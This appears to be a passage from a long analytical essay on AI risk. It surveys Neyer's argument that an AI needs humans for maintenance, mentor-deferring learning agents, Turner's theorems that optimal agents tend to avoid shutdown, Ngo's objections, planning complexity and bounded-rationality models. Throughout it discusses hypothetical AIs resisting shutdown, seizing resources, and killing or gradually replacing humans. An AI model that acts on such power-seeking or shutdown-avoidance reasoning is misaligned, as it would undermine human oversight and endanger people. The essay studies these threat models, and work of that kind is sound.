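The AI researcher Richard Ngo commented on Neyer's post that his reaction to most of the problems was "if I were an AGI, then I'd be able to solve this problem". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's.) He thought a more interesting version would make the strongest case that AIs face a serious risk of breakdown until they invent some particular technology, and he wondered whether nanotechnology was the only one that would be enough.

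Aaro Salosensaari defended Neyer by arguing that answers like this assume what they need to show. An AI that knew only how to upload itself to data centres, and poorly understood what they depend on, might copy itself into every one available. It would then have no free computing power and would have damaged people's ability to build more. This is a fair reply to Ngo, but it doesn't support Neyer's conclusion, because the ignorant AI in the example isn't gentle.

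Work on learning in dangerous environments gives some support to both men. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward for ever, another leads to low reward for ever, and nothing indicates which is which. Intelligence doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence to reason from. It risks missing the high reward if it ignores an untried action, and risks permanent low reward if it tries one.

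Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a harsher result about agents guaranteed to end up acting optimally, from wherever they then are, in any environment that a computer could simulate. This guarantee requires an agent to keep trying everything. If the environment never offers an endless run of near-perfect rewards, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or ends up so restricted that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. This is perhaps the closest thing to a theorem behind Neyer's worry, but it applies only to agents that explore this thoroughly, and a cautious agent can give up the guarantee.

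One way to be cautious is to ask someone who knows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that meets a series of situations and, in each one, can act by itself or ask a mentor what to do. The agent's score is the probability that it gets through the whole series without a catastrophe. In general, the agent must either keep asking or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one every time. This is the permanent dependence that Neyer describes.

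But if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn, and advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, the gap between the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's shrinks to zero as the series gets longer. The share of situations in which the agent asks for advice also shrinks to zero. The 2025 paper extends this to an agent that also has to earn high rewards, in settings where a mistake can permanently cut it off from good states. Cohen and colleagues get a comparable result for an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring falls to zero.

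These agents defer to people while they are learning and then mostly stop, much as the agent in the table stops leaving the region alone once inspection takes few resources. The learning could take a very long time. In the 2025 paper, the guaranteed limit on the agent's average shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving that limit takes about four million times as many steps. An agent may do much better than the limit guarantees, but nothing here shows that a capable AI would learn its dependencies quickly.

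The mentor in these models also supplies only advice. An AI that had learned everything its engineers knew would still need a person or machine to replace its cooling fans.

### Trusting copies and trusting people

Donald Hobson replies to the points about breakdown and copying that an AI can keep spare parts, run redundant systems and have several copies vote. A third copy could break the tie between Neyer's two deadlocked copies. If each of three copies has an independent 5% chance of being faulty, the chance that at least two are faulty is about 0.7%. But voting works only if the faults are independent, and copies that share a design flaw or a mistaken map will all vote the same wrong way. They may also all be waiting for chips from the same factory.

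Hobson also saw a tension in fearing copies while trusting humans, since a copy starts out with the AI's own goals and people never had them. Ngo said he would trust copies of himself much more than the rest of the world, and could imagine being nice to them while turning against everyone else. Salosensaari answered that copies receive different inputs and drift apart, and that one might pretend to cooperate while planning to take the other's resources. An AI could run limited subprograms that prove they still share its goals, but it would then have to solve its own version of the alignment problem, which people have found hard.

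Neyer has a better answer in *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, his entry for a prize offered by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation. He suggests that an AI keep humans as a hedge, because a fault that disabled every copy of it at once might leave people unharmed and able to make repairs. Unlike voting, this deals with flaws that all the copies share. It gives the AI a reason to keep some people alive and competent, but not to leave them in charge. One commenter on the essay expected an AI to keep humans in something like a prison or a zoo.

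### Sudden killing and gradual automation

Ngo's other objection is stronger. He thought Neyer had a good argument against "suddenly killing humans" but not against "gradually automating away all humans". An AI that replaces one kind of worker at a time can check that the replacement works and bring the people back if it doesn't. Mistakes are no longer fatal, and each trial serves as an inspection that takes fairly few resources. Gradual automation moves the AI from the bottom row of the table to the one above.

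Neyer agreed that this could well happen and asked how long it would take. If people spent a century merging with machines and kept the main features of humanity, he would count that as a good outcome. He also doubted that replacing people would make economic sense, because people are general-purpose computers that repair and copy themselves and are made of abundant materials. A commenter asked why the AI would replace people with improved people rather than with robots that do its bidding. Neyer's argument gives no reason, because the AI needs maintenance and it doesn't matter to the AI who or what provides it.

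The Future Fund had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 15%, given that AGI arrives by 2070. Neyer's second essay lowers this to 5% without a calculation. Since Neyer thinks alignment is unsolvable, nearly all of the 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe has to depend on machines needing people. One commenter listed what would have to be true for that: molecular nanotechnology is impossible, robots can't practically maintain the infrastructure, and nobody can engineer a creature that does maintenance much better than humans. If the three claims were independent, each would have to be about 98% likely for all three to have a 95% chance of being true. The list may be too strict, because an AI might need people for decades before any of these alternatives was ready, but 95% still looks much too confident.

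Another commenter thought the crux was how long an AI would have to survive after killing everyone before it could run its own supply chain. It could keep extra copies of its data and leave many of its drives switched off as spares, perhaps for a decade. Chips are the hardest parts to make, but fans, disks and capacitors usually fail sooner.

Neyer proposed watching for fully automated data centres that can keep running without a global supply chain, as a warning sign. Until they exist, an AI that turned on people would be taking a large risk. This seems sensible to monitor, although an AI could affect the timing. As the same commenter pointed out, it might quietly encourage people to do more robotics research and let them build the replacements themselves.

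## Theorems about optimal policies, and whether the optimum tells us about real agents

Neyer assumes that a machine would want to keep running. Turner and colleagues tried to derive something like this from the structure of the agent's world. They asked for what share of all possible goals an agent does best by staying switched on and keeping its options open. Their theorems concern optimal policies in Markov decision processes (MDPs). No AI system follows an optimal policy in anything as complicated as the real world, so the theorems matter for AI risk only if real agents behave somewhat like optimal ones. Richard Ngo argued on LessWrong that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study. Alex Turner, the lead author, disagreed at length but eventually conceded the point.

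### POWER as average success

The theorems start from an MDP without a reward function. The states, actions and transition probabilities stay fixed, and any assignment of rewards to states counts as a goal. An agent is in a strong position if it could do well under many different goals. The optimal value V* measures how well it could do under one of them, so Turner and colleagues average V* over goals, with two corrections:

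POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions, drawn from a probability distribution the theorist chooses. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already in that state and can't change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, since the total would grow without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

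Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one final state for ever and collects the same reward at every step, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. An agent that can move to any of three final states picks the best of them, and the best of three draws averages 3/4. (The best of n draws averages n/(n + 1).)

### Three goals in four

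Suppose an agent can choose between those two positions. Shutting down takes it to a final state D. Staying on takes it to a waiting state W, and from there to a final state A, B or C. If the agent is patient, meaning that γ is very close to 1, only the final state matters. Each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so three in four reward functions favour staying on.

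An impatient agent also cares about the reward in W. It stays on if

(1 − γ) · R(W) + γ · max[R(A), R(B), R(C)] > R(D)

With the same random rewards, this holds with probability 1/2 + γ/4, which is 50% for an agent that looks only one step ahead (γ = 0), 62.5% at γ = 0.5 and 72.5% at γ = 0.9. Since γ can also stand for the chance of surviving each step, a constant risk of breakdown weakens the tendency to stay on but never reverses it in this example.

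### Counting rearrangements

The three-in-four figure would be of little interest if it depended on drawing goals at random, because nobody chooses an AI's goals that way. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function and consider its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. If the four final states have rewards of 9, 5, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to arrange them. The 9 falls on D in six of these and on A, B or C in the other 18, so a patient agent again stays on in three cases out of four.

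The proof works by swapping rewards. If an arrangement makes shutdown best, exchanging the rewards of D and A makes A best, so the agent stays on. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown. One swap guarantees only this, but in the example D can also swap with B or C, so each arrangement favouring shutdown has three counterparts that favour staying on.

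In the general theorems, "most" has the weaker meaning that at least as many permutations count for the claim as against it. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports a later result that the share of permutations in favour grows with the amount of power at stake.

One theorem shows that if one state's options include a copy of another's, apart from the names of the states, then the first state has at least as much POWER as the second under most permutations. A second theorem shows that, under a similar condition on two actions, the one that keeps more options open is optimal under most permutations. Both theorems hold for every value of γ, but their conditions are hard to meet because the options have to match step by step. They don't match in the example, where the agent reaches D in one step and A in two.

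For an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, only the places where it could settle need to match. This version covers many more worlds, and the result about shutdown follows from it. In the game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on the game-over screen, while a player who survives could end up in thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding immediate death, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

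Turner and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that optimal policies seek POWER by definition. In one small world, going north keeps three final states within reach and has a POWER of 3/4, while going north-east keeps two within reach and has a POWER of 2/3. Going north-east is still optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because the best final state is usually one of the two that lie that way, and going north would take longer to reach it.

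### What the proofs assume

The proofs require an optimal policy, a finite world and full observability. The swap argument depends heavily on optimality, because it moves the highest reward from D to A and assumes that the agent will follow. An agent that had never discovered A would not. A finite world ensures that an optimal policy exists and that the number of permutations is finite. Full observability lets the policy depend on the state itself, so the agent always knows whether it is in W. The agent also acts as though it knew the transition probabilities. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the approach, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, to agents that act suboptimally or can't observe the full state.

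The count also gives every permutation the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some permutations are much more likely than others in practice. They reply only that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The result also depends on how the model divides the world into states. If shutdown led to five final states that the agent could tell apart, and staying on still led to three, five goals in eight would favour shutdown. (Thorstad bases an objection on a similar example.) Turner answers that the theorist isn't free to choose the number of states, because the format of the agent's inputs fixes it. A program that receives Pac-Man's screen as its input either can or can't distinguish five versions of the game-over screen, and anyone can check which. This seems right for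 a video game, but it is less clear what the corresponding check would be for a system that forms its own categories.

Finally, rewards attach to states and add up over time. Turner accepted that the tendency might disappear among goals that rank entire histories of the universe, since any behaviour is optimal for some such goal.

In the 2021 version of the paper, Turner and colleagues warned that their results don't mathematically prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They still expected the main conclusions to generalise, because researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) are trying to bring learned policies closer to the optimum.

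### Ngo's case against the optimum

Ngo began by agreeing that a highly intelligent planner with no goals of its own would probably develop strong instrumental goals if someone trained it on a random reward function. But developers start with a randomly initialised neural network, which with such a reward function would probably get stuck at some mediocre strategy and never form the concept of a goal. They also choose the reward functions along the way. Ngo thought they might therefore end up with intelligent systems that lacked whatever it takes to be ambitious on a large scale.

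Turner accepted this and explained that he had mostly been discussing optimal policies. Ngo answered that it was misguided to think about those at all. He argued that the optimal policy for a human would be the arrangement of neurons that maximises reproductive fitness, and that people with such brains would probably be born knowing vast amounts. Knowing this doesn't help predict what actual people do.

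Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually, and that optimal behaviour is easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour. Turner also argued that if a safety plan would fail at the optimum, its author needs a good explanation of why training will not reach it.

The first reply is weak, as Turner partly admitted, because the proofs cover algorithms that keep a separate table entry for every state, and nobody uses those for serious work. Ngo added that almost none of the proofs hold once a neural network replaces the table. The last reply is much better. If a plan is safe only because the system isn't very good at its task, every improvement to the system makes the plan less safe.

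Ngo mainly argued that the optimal policy in anything like the real world is "absurdly, impossibly complex, and requires infinite compute". In his view it was a model of something other than intelligence, not just an inaccurate model of intelligence. AIXI, for example, is brute-force search, which is totally different from intelligence and only looks the same when resources are infinite. An optimal policy in the form of a table supplies the right actions without the skill of working them out.

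He compared such models to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. He also did not think that anyone had to understand the optimum before making predictions. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, an AI that plays it, was not going to take over the world.

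Turner compared his approach to the physicist's spherical cow, where you first work out how a sphere rolls downhill and then add whichever features of real cows turn out to matter. Ngo replied that Turner's sphere had infinite weight, and that the model seemed to predict the cow would roll down the hill but actually predicted that the cow would become a black hole and the hill would fall in.

Turner then gave an argument that doesn't assume the agent is optimal. He couldn't say how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he was sure Kasparov wouldn't let him give checkmate in two moves. Similarly, people can see that most goals are easier to achieve by staying on than by shutting down. If we can come up with a better plan than shutting down, a capable AI can too.

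He contrasted this with an inference that he agreed was bad. Suppose the laws of physics gave godlike powers to anyone who performed a certain convoluted series of actions. For almost every goal, the optimal policy would be to perform that series, but it would be foolish to expect a real agent to do so, because it wouldn't know the series existed.

Ngo's last objection was that instrumental convergence is about how a system pursues the goals it has learned, and those goals may be nothing like a sample of reward functions. If neural networks turned out to be very good at learning to follow rules and very bad at learning to plan towards outcomes, they could do well on almost any reward function without developing instrumental goals. He expected Turner to object that a rule-follower wouldn't reach the optimum, but thought this only showed the problem with using the optimum. Turner granted that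 the gap between rewards and learned goals was important, but remained "highly skeptical" that studying the idealised theory made anyone's reasoning worse, and Ngo left the discussion there.

### What Turner conceded

Turner later added a note to the exchange that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies. He called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less useful. He kept one claim, that the theorems have interesting implications for an agent's internal utility function, as applied to the categories the agent uses to plan.

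In the shutdown example, A, B, C and D would then be outcomes that the system tells apart and ranks when it makes plans, and it wouldn't matter which states its trainers had rewarded. Ngo's last objection doesn't defeat this version of the claim, but the claim now requires evidence that a given AI system contains such a ranking and acts on it, which the theorems don't provide.

Turner's other later comments are harsher. By May 2023 he considered the theorems technically correct and practically irrelevant to alignment. In a 2024 memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that he had misspent thousands of hours proving them because he had believed that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximise reward. In modern methods, he explains, the reward mainly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network, which doesn't imply that the network will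 try to maximise reward.

He also described himself as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", joking about this paper and its sequel. Two years earlier, he had estimated in his thesis that unaligned AI had about a 70% chance of wiping out humanity within fifty years.

Turner still takes seriously the kind of power-seeking agent that the theorems describe, but he no longer thinks that counting reward functions shows how likely anyone is to build one. A commenter on the memo asked about training a system for a very long time, in a rich environment that rewards outcomes, until it learned to pursue specific outcomes in all kinds of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because people who train for agency may well get it.

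### When a limit is informative

Turner's concession doesn't settle whether optimal agents are a good guide to very capable ones. Physicists face a similar question when they treat a gas as if it had infinitely many molecules. They might be using what Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, calls an approximation, which is an inexact description of the real system, such as a formula for a falling stone's speed that ignores air resistance. Or they might be using an idealisation, which is a second system, real or imaginary, that resembles the first in some respects, such as a stone falling in a vacuum. The second system's other properties may not match those of the first.

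Idealisations often go wrong when the second system is the limit of a series of systems. Norton illustrates this with shapes that grow forever, comparing their ratio of surface area to volume as they grow with the ratio at the limit.

| Shape that grows | Ratio approaches | Shape at the limit | Ratio at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule of radius 1, longer and longer | 2 | Infinite cylinder | 2 |
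| Ellipsoid of radius 1, longer and longer | 3π/4, about 2.36 | Infinite cylinder | 2 |
| Sphere, larger and larger | 0 | None | – |

The infinite cylinder is a good stand-in for a long capsule but a poor one for a long ellipsoid. There is no infinite sphere, because all its points would have to be infinitely far from the centre, and no such points exist. Even so, the limiting values 2.36 and 0 are good approximations for a very long ellipsoid and a very large sphere. Norton concludes that when the finite systems and the infinite one conflict, we should go by the finite systems.

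The corresponding series for AI is a series of agents with the same goal in the same world, but with increasing computing power. In the finite worlds of the theorems the limit exists, because every finite MDP has an optimal policy and enough calculation will find it. The real world may be more like the sphere. If the optimal policy needs infinite computation, as Ngo says, no machine could run it. Turner's argument could still hold, depending on whether the behaviour of limited agents stabilises as they improve, and how soon.

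An agent can prefer staying on for most goals long before it has found most of its options. Suppose staying on leads to 100 final states and the agent knows how to reach only ten of them. It prefers staying on if any of the ten is better than shutdown, which with independent random rewards is true for 10 goals in 11, or 91%. An optimal agent can reach all 100 and prefers staying on for 100 goals in 101, or 99%. An agent that has found a tenth of its options therefore prefers staying on almost as often as one that has found them all. This calculation quantifies Turner's Kasparov argument and supports it.

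The theorem is also more informative when the agent accepts only results close to the best possible. In the example with three final states, if a patient agent accepts any average reward within 0.1 of the best possible, about 65% of reward functions still require it to stay on, 16% require it to shut down, and 19% let it do either. If it accepts anything within 0.5 of the best, 72% let it do either, and we can infer very little from the theorem about what it will do.

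Turner and colleagues themselves describe a world in which the limit is misleading. The agent can go left or right, and the number of available actions is 10^(10^10). The left side has two final states, and half of the actions lead to each. The right side has three final states. One action leads to the first, one leads to the second, and all the others lead to the third.

With the usual random rewards, going right has a POWER of 3/4 and going left has 2/3. But a learner that hasn't found the two rare actions can reach only one final state on the right, so going right is worth 1/2 to it, and it does better on the left. More computing power would eventually reverse this, but a machine that had tried a million actions per second since the Big Bang would have tried only about 4 × 10^23 actions. Turner and colleagues compare the rare actions to a winning lottery ticket. Some policy picks the right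 ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win.

So the optimum is a good guide to a limited agent's behaviour when the agent can easily find the advantage in question, but a bad one when only a few of many options provide it. Resisting shutdown involves both situations. An agent may easily see that it could achieve more by staying on. In the example it can then simply choose to stay on, but in reality people might decide to switch it off, and it would need a way to stop them. Turner and colleagues say that optimal agents would generally do so "if physically possible". A limited agent would also have to find a way, which may be far harder than seeing why it would want one.

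Finding a method doesn't require a perfect plan, though. Turner imagines someone arguing in 1940 that Hitler could not conquer the world because organising supply lines to North America would involve NP-hard problems, for which nobody has a fast method that always finds the best answer. The argument is obviously bad, because an army can manage with supply lines that are good enough. The example is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the difficulty of optimal planning makes AI safe. It also means the danger, if there is one, has to come from what good but imperfect planners can do, which the theorems don't address.

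As with the ellipsoid, reasoning from the limit leads to the wrong answer for at least one drive, the drive to acquire computing power. Only limited agents have any use for more of it, so on Norton's principle, anyone who wants to know whether AI systems would try to acquire it should study limited agents and ignore the optimal one.

All of this concerns agents that get better at pursuing a fixed goal. Training, by contrast, changes what the system does and perhaps what it wants, and it may not lead towards the optimal policy. Turner's memo quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from a limited set of examples. Almost all the functions that fit the examples perfectly get most other sums wrong, so someone who simply counted functions would wrongly predict that the network would fail on new sums. Training strongly favours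 some functions over others, for reasons that researchers only partly understand. Similarly, three permutations in four favour staying on, but training could produce an agent that favours staying on much more often than that, or almost never.

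## The cost of planning, and agents that have to pay it

An agent has to search for an optimal policy, and the models so far have left out the computation this takes. The amount depends on what the agent can see. If it always sees the full state, it can work backwards from the last step, using the values of later states to compare actions in earlier ones. In a world with two states, two actions and ten steps, this takes about 80 multiplications.

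If the agent gets only incomplete signals, a plan has to specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive. With two actions and two possible observations, a five-step plan contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices between two actions, so there are 2^31 possible plans, or about two billion. For ten steps, there are 2^1023 possible plans, or about 9 × 10^307.

Planning doesn't require checking every possible plan. In the tiger problem, the best plan is a short rule based on how often the agent has heard the tiger on each side. The number of possible plans therefore rules out only the crudest method, which is to check them one at a time. Whether every method becomes impractical on large problems is a question for complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

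### How hard optimal planning is

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis answered much of this question in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). When the agent sees the state, an algorithm can find an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. That size includes the number of states, which can be enormous. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 states, which is more than 10^30.

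When the agent gets only partial signals, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems. Even with unlimited computation beforehand, a designer most likely could not, in general, give the agent an optimal policy that it could run with a reasonable amount of time and memory. If that is right, extensive training can't get round the difficulty, at least if the policy has to be exactly optimal.

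An agent that observes nothing has an easier problem. Its plan is a single list of actions, and if it chooses between two actions at each of ten steps, there are only 1,024 possible lists.

These results assume a limited number of steps. Without a limit, planning under partial observability is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Madani and colleagues proved this in 1999, and *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains what it means in practice. An algorithm looking for a plan that succeeds with at least a certain probability can try longer and longer plans, and will eventually find one if it exists. If none exists, the algorithm may run forever, and in general you can't tell when to stop it.

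*Decision-Theoretic Planning* extends this to near-optimal plans, even when later rewards count for less. That seems too strong if "near-optimal" means within a fixed margin of the best. In the tiger problem with γ = 0.95, everything after the first 150 steps or so is worth less than one point in total, so an agent willing to lose a point can ignore those later steps and search a finite set of plans. But that set is far too large to search exhaustively. Clever methods help in many cases but offer few guarantees. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, polynomial-time algorithms for several kinds of POMDP can't guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best one unless some widely held conjectures are false.

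### AIXI, which no computer can run

The agent in a POMDP at least knows the laws of its world. AIXI doesn't. Hutter's design treats every possible environment as a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards as output. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), so a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI discards the programs that don't fit what it has seen, and chooses its next action by

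a(t) = argmax Σ … max Σ [ r(t) + … + r(m) ] · Σ 2^(−length(q))

The last sum runs over the programs q that fit the history. Each "max" is a choice of action, and each Σ before the brackets sums over everything the agent might then observe, up to the final step m.

AIXI needs very little experience to learn, but it needs infinite computation. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, note that if a predictor who already knew the true laws would make E errors, AIXI's method of prediction makes at most E plus an amount that grows with the square root of E. The method needs infinite computation because some programs run forever without producing their next output, and no algorithm can identify all of them. A real computer could keep improving its estimates by running more programs for longer, but it could never determine what the programs that had not yet produced their next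 output would add to those estimates.

Leike and Hutter asked whether a computer could at least approach AIXI. They call an agent limit computable if some program produces a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. They propose limit computability as a minimum standard for any ideal of a perfect agent. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls agents that nobody can approximate in practice "useless".

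AIXI isn't limit computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and no finite calculation can rule out a tiny difference between them. Another is that the usual definition of value over an infinite future considers only environments that continue for ever, and no algorithm can determine which ones do. Leike and Hutter fix both problems, and obtain a limit computable agent, by defining value one step at a time and accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best.

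This partly answers the question that Norton's shapes raised. A computer can produce a series of answers that converges on those of a slightly suboptimal version of AIXI, but not on those of AIXI itself. The proof doesn't show how long the series takes to get close, so it doesn't help predict what a machine of a given size would do.

If an agent knows the laws of its world, and those laws are computable, an algorithm can find a policy within ε of the best. AIXI's incomputability therefore comes from not knowing the laws. The table shows how the difficulty of finding a policy changes with what the agent lacks.

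| What the agent lacks | How hard it is to find the best plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing: it sees the state and actions have certain effects | Very fast on many processors at once |
| Certainty about the effects of actions (MDP) | Polynomial time, but many processors probably help little |
| Any observations, with limited steps | NP-complete |
| A full view of the state, with limited steps (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete |
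| A full view of the state, with unlimited steps | Undecidable |
| Knowledge of the laws (AIXI) | Not even limit computable |

Dropping perfect information therefore makes the assumption of free computation much more extravagant, because an agent that knows less generally has to consider more.

All these results concern worst-case guarantees. Like the army in Turner's supply-line example, a real agent can be competent and dangerous without solving such problems exactly.

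### Counting deliberation as a cost

Bounded rationality means choosing well with limited information, time and computation. Its oldest formal version is Simon's satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Suppose that an agent's options are worth random amounts between 0 and 1, and that examining each one takes 0.001 off the agent's total. An agent that insists on the very best option never stops looking. One that takes the first option above 0.9 examines ten on average and gets 0.95, or 0.94 after subtracting for the search. One that holds out for 0.99 examines 100 and is left with 0.895. The best threshold is about 0.955, and an agent that satisfices with that threshold is maximising its expected total once the search is counted.

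Simon described well how people and firms decide, but Russell and Subramanian observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that his description never became a general recipe for designing agents. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good came closer to such a recipe with "type II rationality", the maximisation of expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". A chess program that was rational in this sense would examine exactly those lines of play that led to the best move it could find in the time available. But working out which lines to examine also takes time, and may be harder than choosing the move.

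Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by asking for the best program instead of the best move or the best train of thought. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine M and a set of environments E if

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

L_M is the set of programs that M can run, and V is the expected utility of running program l on M. The formula has no separate term for thinking time because V already includes the consequences of acting late. A chess program that searches every game to its end would find perfect moves but lose on time. On a computer with 8 megabytes of memory there are 2^67,108,864 possible programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules, although nobody knows which.

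For simpler tasks, Russell and Subramanian can construct the best program. One of their examples is a mail sorter that jams if it hasn't dealt with a letter before the next arrives. Suppose it has three methods of reading an address, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take two, five and seven seconds. The next letter arrives at a random moment within ten seconds. The most accurate method finishes before then only 30% of the time, so its expected quality is 0.21. The five-second method's is 0.25, and no sequence of the three methods does better.

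The best mail-sorting program needn't contain a goal or make plans. V measures its success by the designer's utility function, which Russell and Subramanian stress lies outside the agent. Under bounded optimality, the question about power-seeking therefore becomes whether any of the programs that do best on a given machine resist shutdown or gather resources, rather than what an agent would decide if it thought things through. For a mail sorter, none do, because its only actions are to reject letters or send them to bins.

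The definition still contains an argmax. It limits the agent's computation but assumes a designer with unlimited computation, who would have to find the best of 2^67,108,864 programs. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, which a program meets if it would match the best one when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. This makes the designer's task more realistic, but mostly for programs built from parts whose speed and quality the designer already knows.

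Limits can also make agents behave better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a fixed number of rounds, perfect reasoners defect every time. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, the players have an essentially cooperative equilibrium. This slightly supports Waser and Hall, who expected intelligent machines to cooperate, although here the machines cooperate because of their limits.

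### Defaults, incentives and the strength of optimisation

Applying bounded optimality requires a particular machine. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, offer a rougher model that needs only three ingredients: the utility U(a) of each action, the probability p0(a) that the agent would take that action by default, without thinking, and a number β for how much thinking it can afford. The probability that it takes action a is then

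p(a) ∝ p0(a) · exp(β · U(a))

where ∝ means that the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. When β is 0 the agent follows its default, and as β grows without limit it always takes the best action. These probabilities are the ones that maximise

Σ p(a) · U(a) − (1/β) · Σ p(a) · log[ p(a) / p0(a) ]

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures, in units of information, how far the agent has moved from its default, and 1/β is the cost per unit. Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three conditions: the cost of a change depends only on probabilities, the costs of successive changes add up, and settling on something less probable costs more. They also relate this cost to the physical energy that computing requires.

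Suppose an AI can either seize some resources, which is worth 1.2 to it, or comply with its instructions, which is worth 1.0. By default, it seizes the resources 1% of the time. The table also includes an AI that seizes them by default one time in a million.

| β | Chance of seizing, default 1% | Chance of seizing, default one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
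| 50 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 99.8% |

As optimisation gets stronger, the AI's behaviour depends less on its default and more on its incentives. Moving from a 1% chance of seizing to certainty takes log(100), or about 4.6 units of information. At β = 10, that change would cost 0.46, more than the 0.2 the AI could gain, so it stays close to its default. At β = 50, the same change costs only 0.09 and is well worth making.

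The AI is equally likely to seize or comply when β is about 23. If its default probability of seizing is one in a million, this tipping point rises to about 69. Making seizing ten thousand times rarer by default therefore protects people only until the optimisation is three times as strong, because the tipping point depends on the logarithm of the default probability. Changing the incentive is more effective. Halving the advantage of seizing doubles the tipping point, and if seizing is worth less than complying, there is no tipping point. If seizing is worth 0.9, an AI with a 1% default seizes only 0.4% of the time at β = 10, and less often as β increases.

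*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes a way to make such choices without evaluating every option, if the agent knows how good the best one is. The agent draws options at random from its default until it accepts one, and it is less likely to accept an option the further that option falls short of the best. The AI in the example draws "seize" about once in a hundred tries and always accepts it. At β = 10 it accepts "comply" 14% of the time, so it settles after about seven draws, usually before "seize" comes up. At β = 50 it accepts "comply" only once in 22,000 times, so it makes about 100 draws, which is usually enough for "seize" to come up.

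The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure β in a real AI system. The model also treats the default and the utilities as independent, although training probably affects both. But it gives a reason to distrust an AI's good record if that record depends mainly on the AI rarely considering bad options.

### Whether limited agents still seek power

Turner and colleagues proved their original theorems only for optimal policies. Researchers have since made three attempts to drop some part of that assumption.

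In an appendix to his thesis, Turner redefined POWER for suboptimal agents by replacing the best possible policy for each goal with the best policy that the agent knows. His example is the world with the "winning lottery ticket" actions, which has five final states, two of them almost impossible to find. With independent random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random starts with a POWER of 1/2. Once it learns to reach the three easy states, its POWER is 3/4, and if it ever finds the other two, its POWER will be 5/6. The world and the agent's position in it stay the same throughout, so a limited agent can gain POWER by improving its policy as well as by moving to a better position. Turner doesn't prove that limited agents tend to do either, and applying the definition requires knowing which policy the agent would come up with for every possible goal.

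Turner and Tadepalli do have a theorem, which applies to any rule that turns a parameter θ, such as a list of utilities, into a choice. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as shutting down and staying on. The rule is n-retargetable from A to B if, for every θ, there are n ways to rearrange it that meet three conditions:

- Whenever a version of θ makes A more likely than B, each of the n rearrangements produces a version that makes B more likely than A.
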